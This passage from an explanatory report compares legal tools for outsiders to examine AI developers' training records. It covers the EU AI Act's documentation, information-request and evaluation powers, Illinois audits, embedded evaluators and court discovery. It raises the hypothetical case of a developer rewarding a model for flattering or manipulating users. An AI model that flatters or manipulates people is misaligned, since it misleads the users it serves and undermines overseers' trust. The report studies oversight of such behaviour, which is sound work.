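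The case shows that outsiders can examine a developer's training data and private documents without making them public. But the newspapers were searching for their own articles, which is much easier than finding an unknown pattern in preference data. The conversation logs show what ChatGPT wrote, not what training rewarded. The journal could be better evidence of intent than the training data or the logs, but a private auditor can't order a company's president to hand one over. Someone who suspects a developer of rewarding flattery would first need a legal claim to which the training records were relevant.

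### The European Union's powers

The EU AI Act gives regulators access without a lawsuit. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, to keep technical documentation. They must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, or to national authorities. Annex XI lists the minimum contents:

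- The provider must describe the training process and explain its main design choices, including "what the model is designed to optimise for".
- It must describe the type and origin of the training data, how much there was, and how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned it.
- For models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, it must also describe any adaptations to the model, including alignment and fine-tuning.

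The requirement to explain what the model optimizes for nearly covers rewarded behavior, but a developer could truthfully write that its model optimizes the scores of a reward model trained on human preferences. That would be true whether the reward model rewards flattery or penalizes it. Annex XI requires a description of the data but not the data itself, and it doesn't mention rater guidelines.

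Article 53 also requires a public summary of the training content. The Commission's template covers every stage of training, including post-training. Under the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, and should take account of trade secrets. Like California's summary, it can show that a developer used a kind of data, but not what the model learned from it.

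The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand the technical documentation and any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. It must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and specify what information it wants. It could request preference data or rater guidelines, but only if they are relevant to a duty in the Act, and the Act contains no general requirement that a model follow its developer's specification.

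The connection is easier to make for models with systemic risk, because Article 55 requires their providers to assess and reduce those risks. If a provider claimed to have trained its model not to manipulate people, the Commission could argue that it needed the relevant guidelines and ratings to check the claim. It would have a weaker case for demanding guidelines on tone or emojis.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through APIs or other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention training data, so an evaluator who needed the ratings would probably also need a request under Article 91. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 percent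 of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and limits authorities to requesting what is strictly necessary. These protections answer much of the objection that disclosure would help competitors, but they also mean the public may never see the evidence behind the Commission's conclusions.

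### Illinois audits and embedded evaluators

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. SB 315, enacted in 2026, requires annual audits starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must check whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so.

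Under the Illinois law, the auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes to comply, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that access is subject to reasonable security protocols and that the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied.

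Whether the auditor can see preference data or rater guidelines therefore depends on what the audit has to check. The law requires developers to publish a framework for managing serious risks. If a developer committed in that framework to train models to refuse help with biological weapons, the auditor could reasonably ask for the ratings and instructions used in that training. The auditor would have much less basis for requesting the guide on flattery, because the framework is unlikely to include a general rule about the model's tone.

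Developers can also volunteer access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to the idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would match this commitment. Bank supervision offers a precedent. NTIA cites a commenter who recommended following the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which places a team inside every major bank in the city.

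An embedded evaluator could read a guide as soon as the developer issued it, ask staff what an ambiguous rule meant, and see which ratings went into each training run. This would avoid many of the problems of reconstructing events from files years later. However, working on site doesn't give the evaluator a right to open every file. Without written terms that name preference data, rater guidelines and grader prompts, the developer could limit the evaluator to testing finished models. Unlike a bank, which can't remove its supervisors, the developer could also end a voluntary arrangement when a finding became embarrassing.

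The table compares what each of these instruments covers.

| Instrument | Records covered | Who sees them | Post-training data | Rater guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | High-level summary of datasets | Public | In summary only | Not among the required topics |
| EU public summary, Article 53 | Summary of training content | Public | In summary only | Not required |
| EU technical documentation, Annex XI | Description of data, training methods and design choices | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Described, not supplied | Not named |
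| EU information requests, Article 91 | Documentation and other information needed to assess compliance | Commission | If needed to assess compliance | If needed to assess compliance |
| EU evaluations, Article 92 | Access to the model, including source code | AI Office and appointed experts | Not named | Not named |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Independent auditor | If reasonably necessary | If reasonably necessary |
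| *The New York Times v. OpenAI* | Training datasets, confidential documents and output logs | Newspapers' lawyers and approved experts | If relevant to the copyright claims | If relevant to the copyright claims |
| Embedded evaluators | Set by agreement with the developer | Evaluators | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
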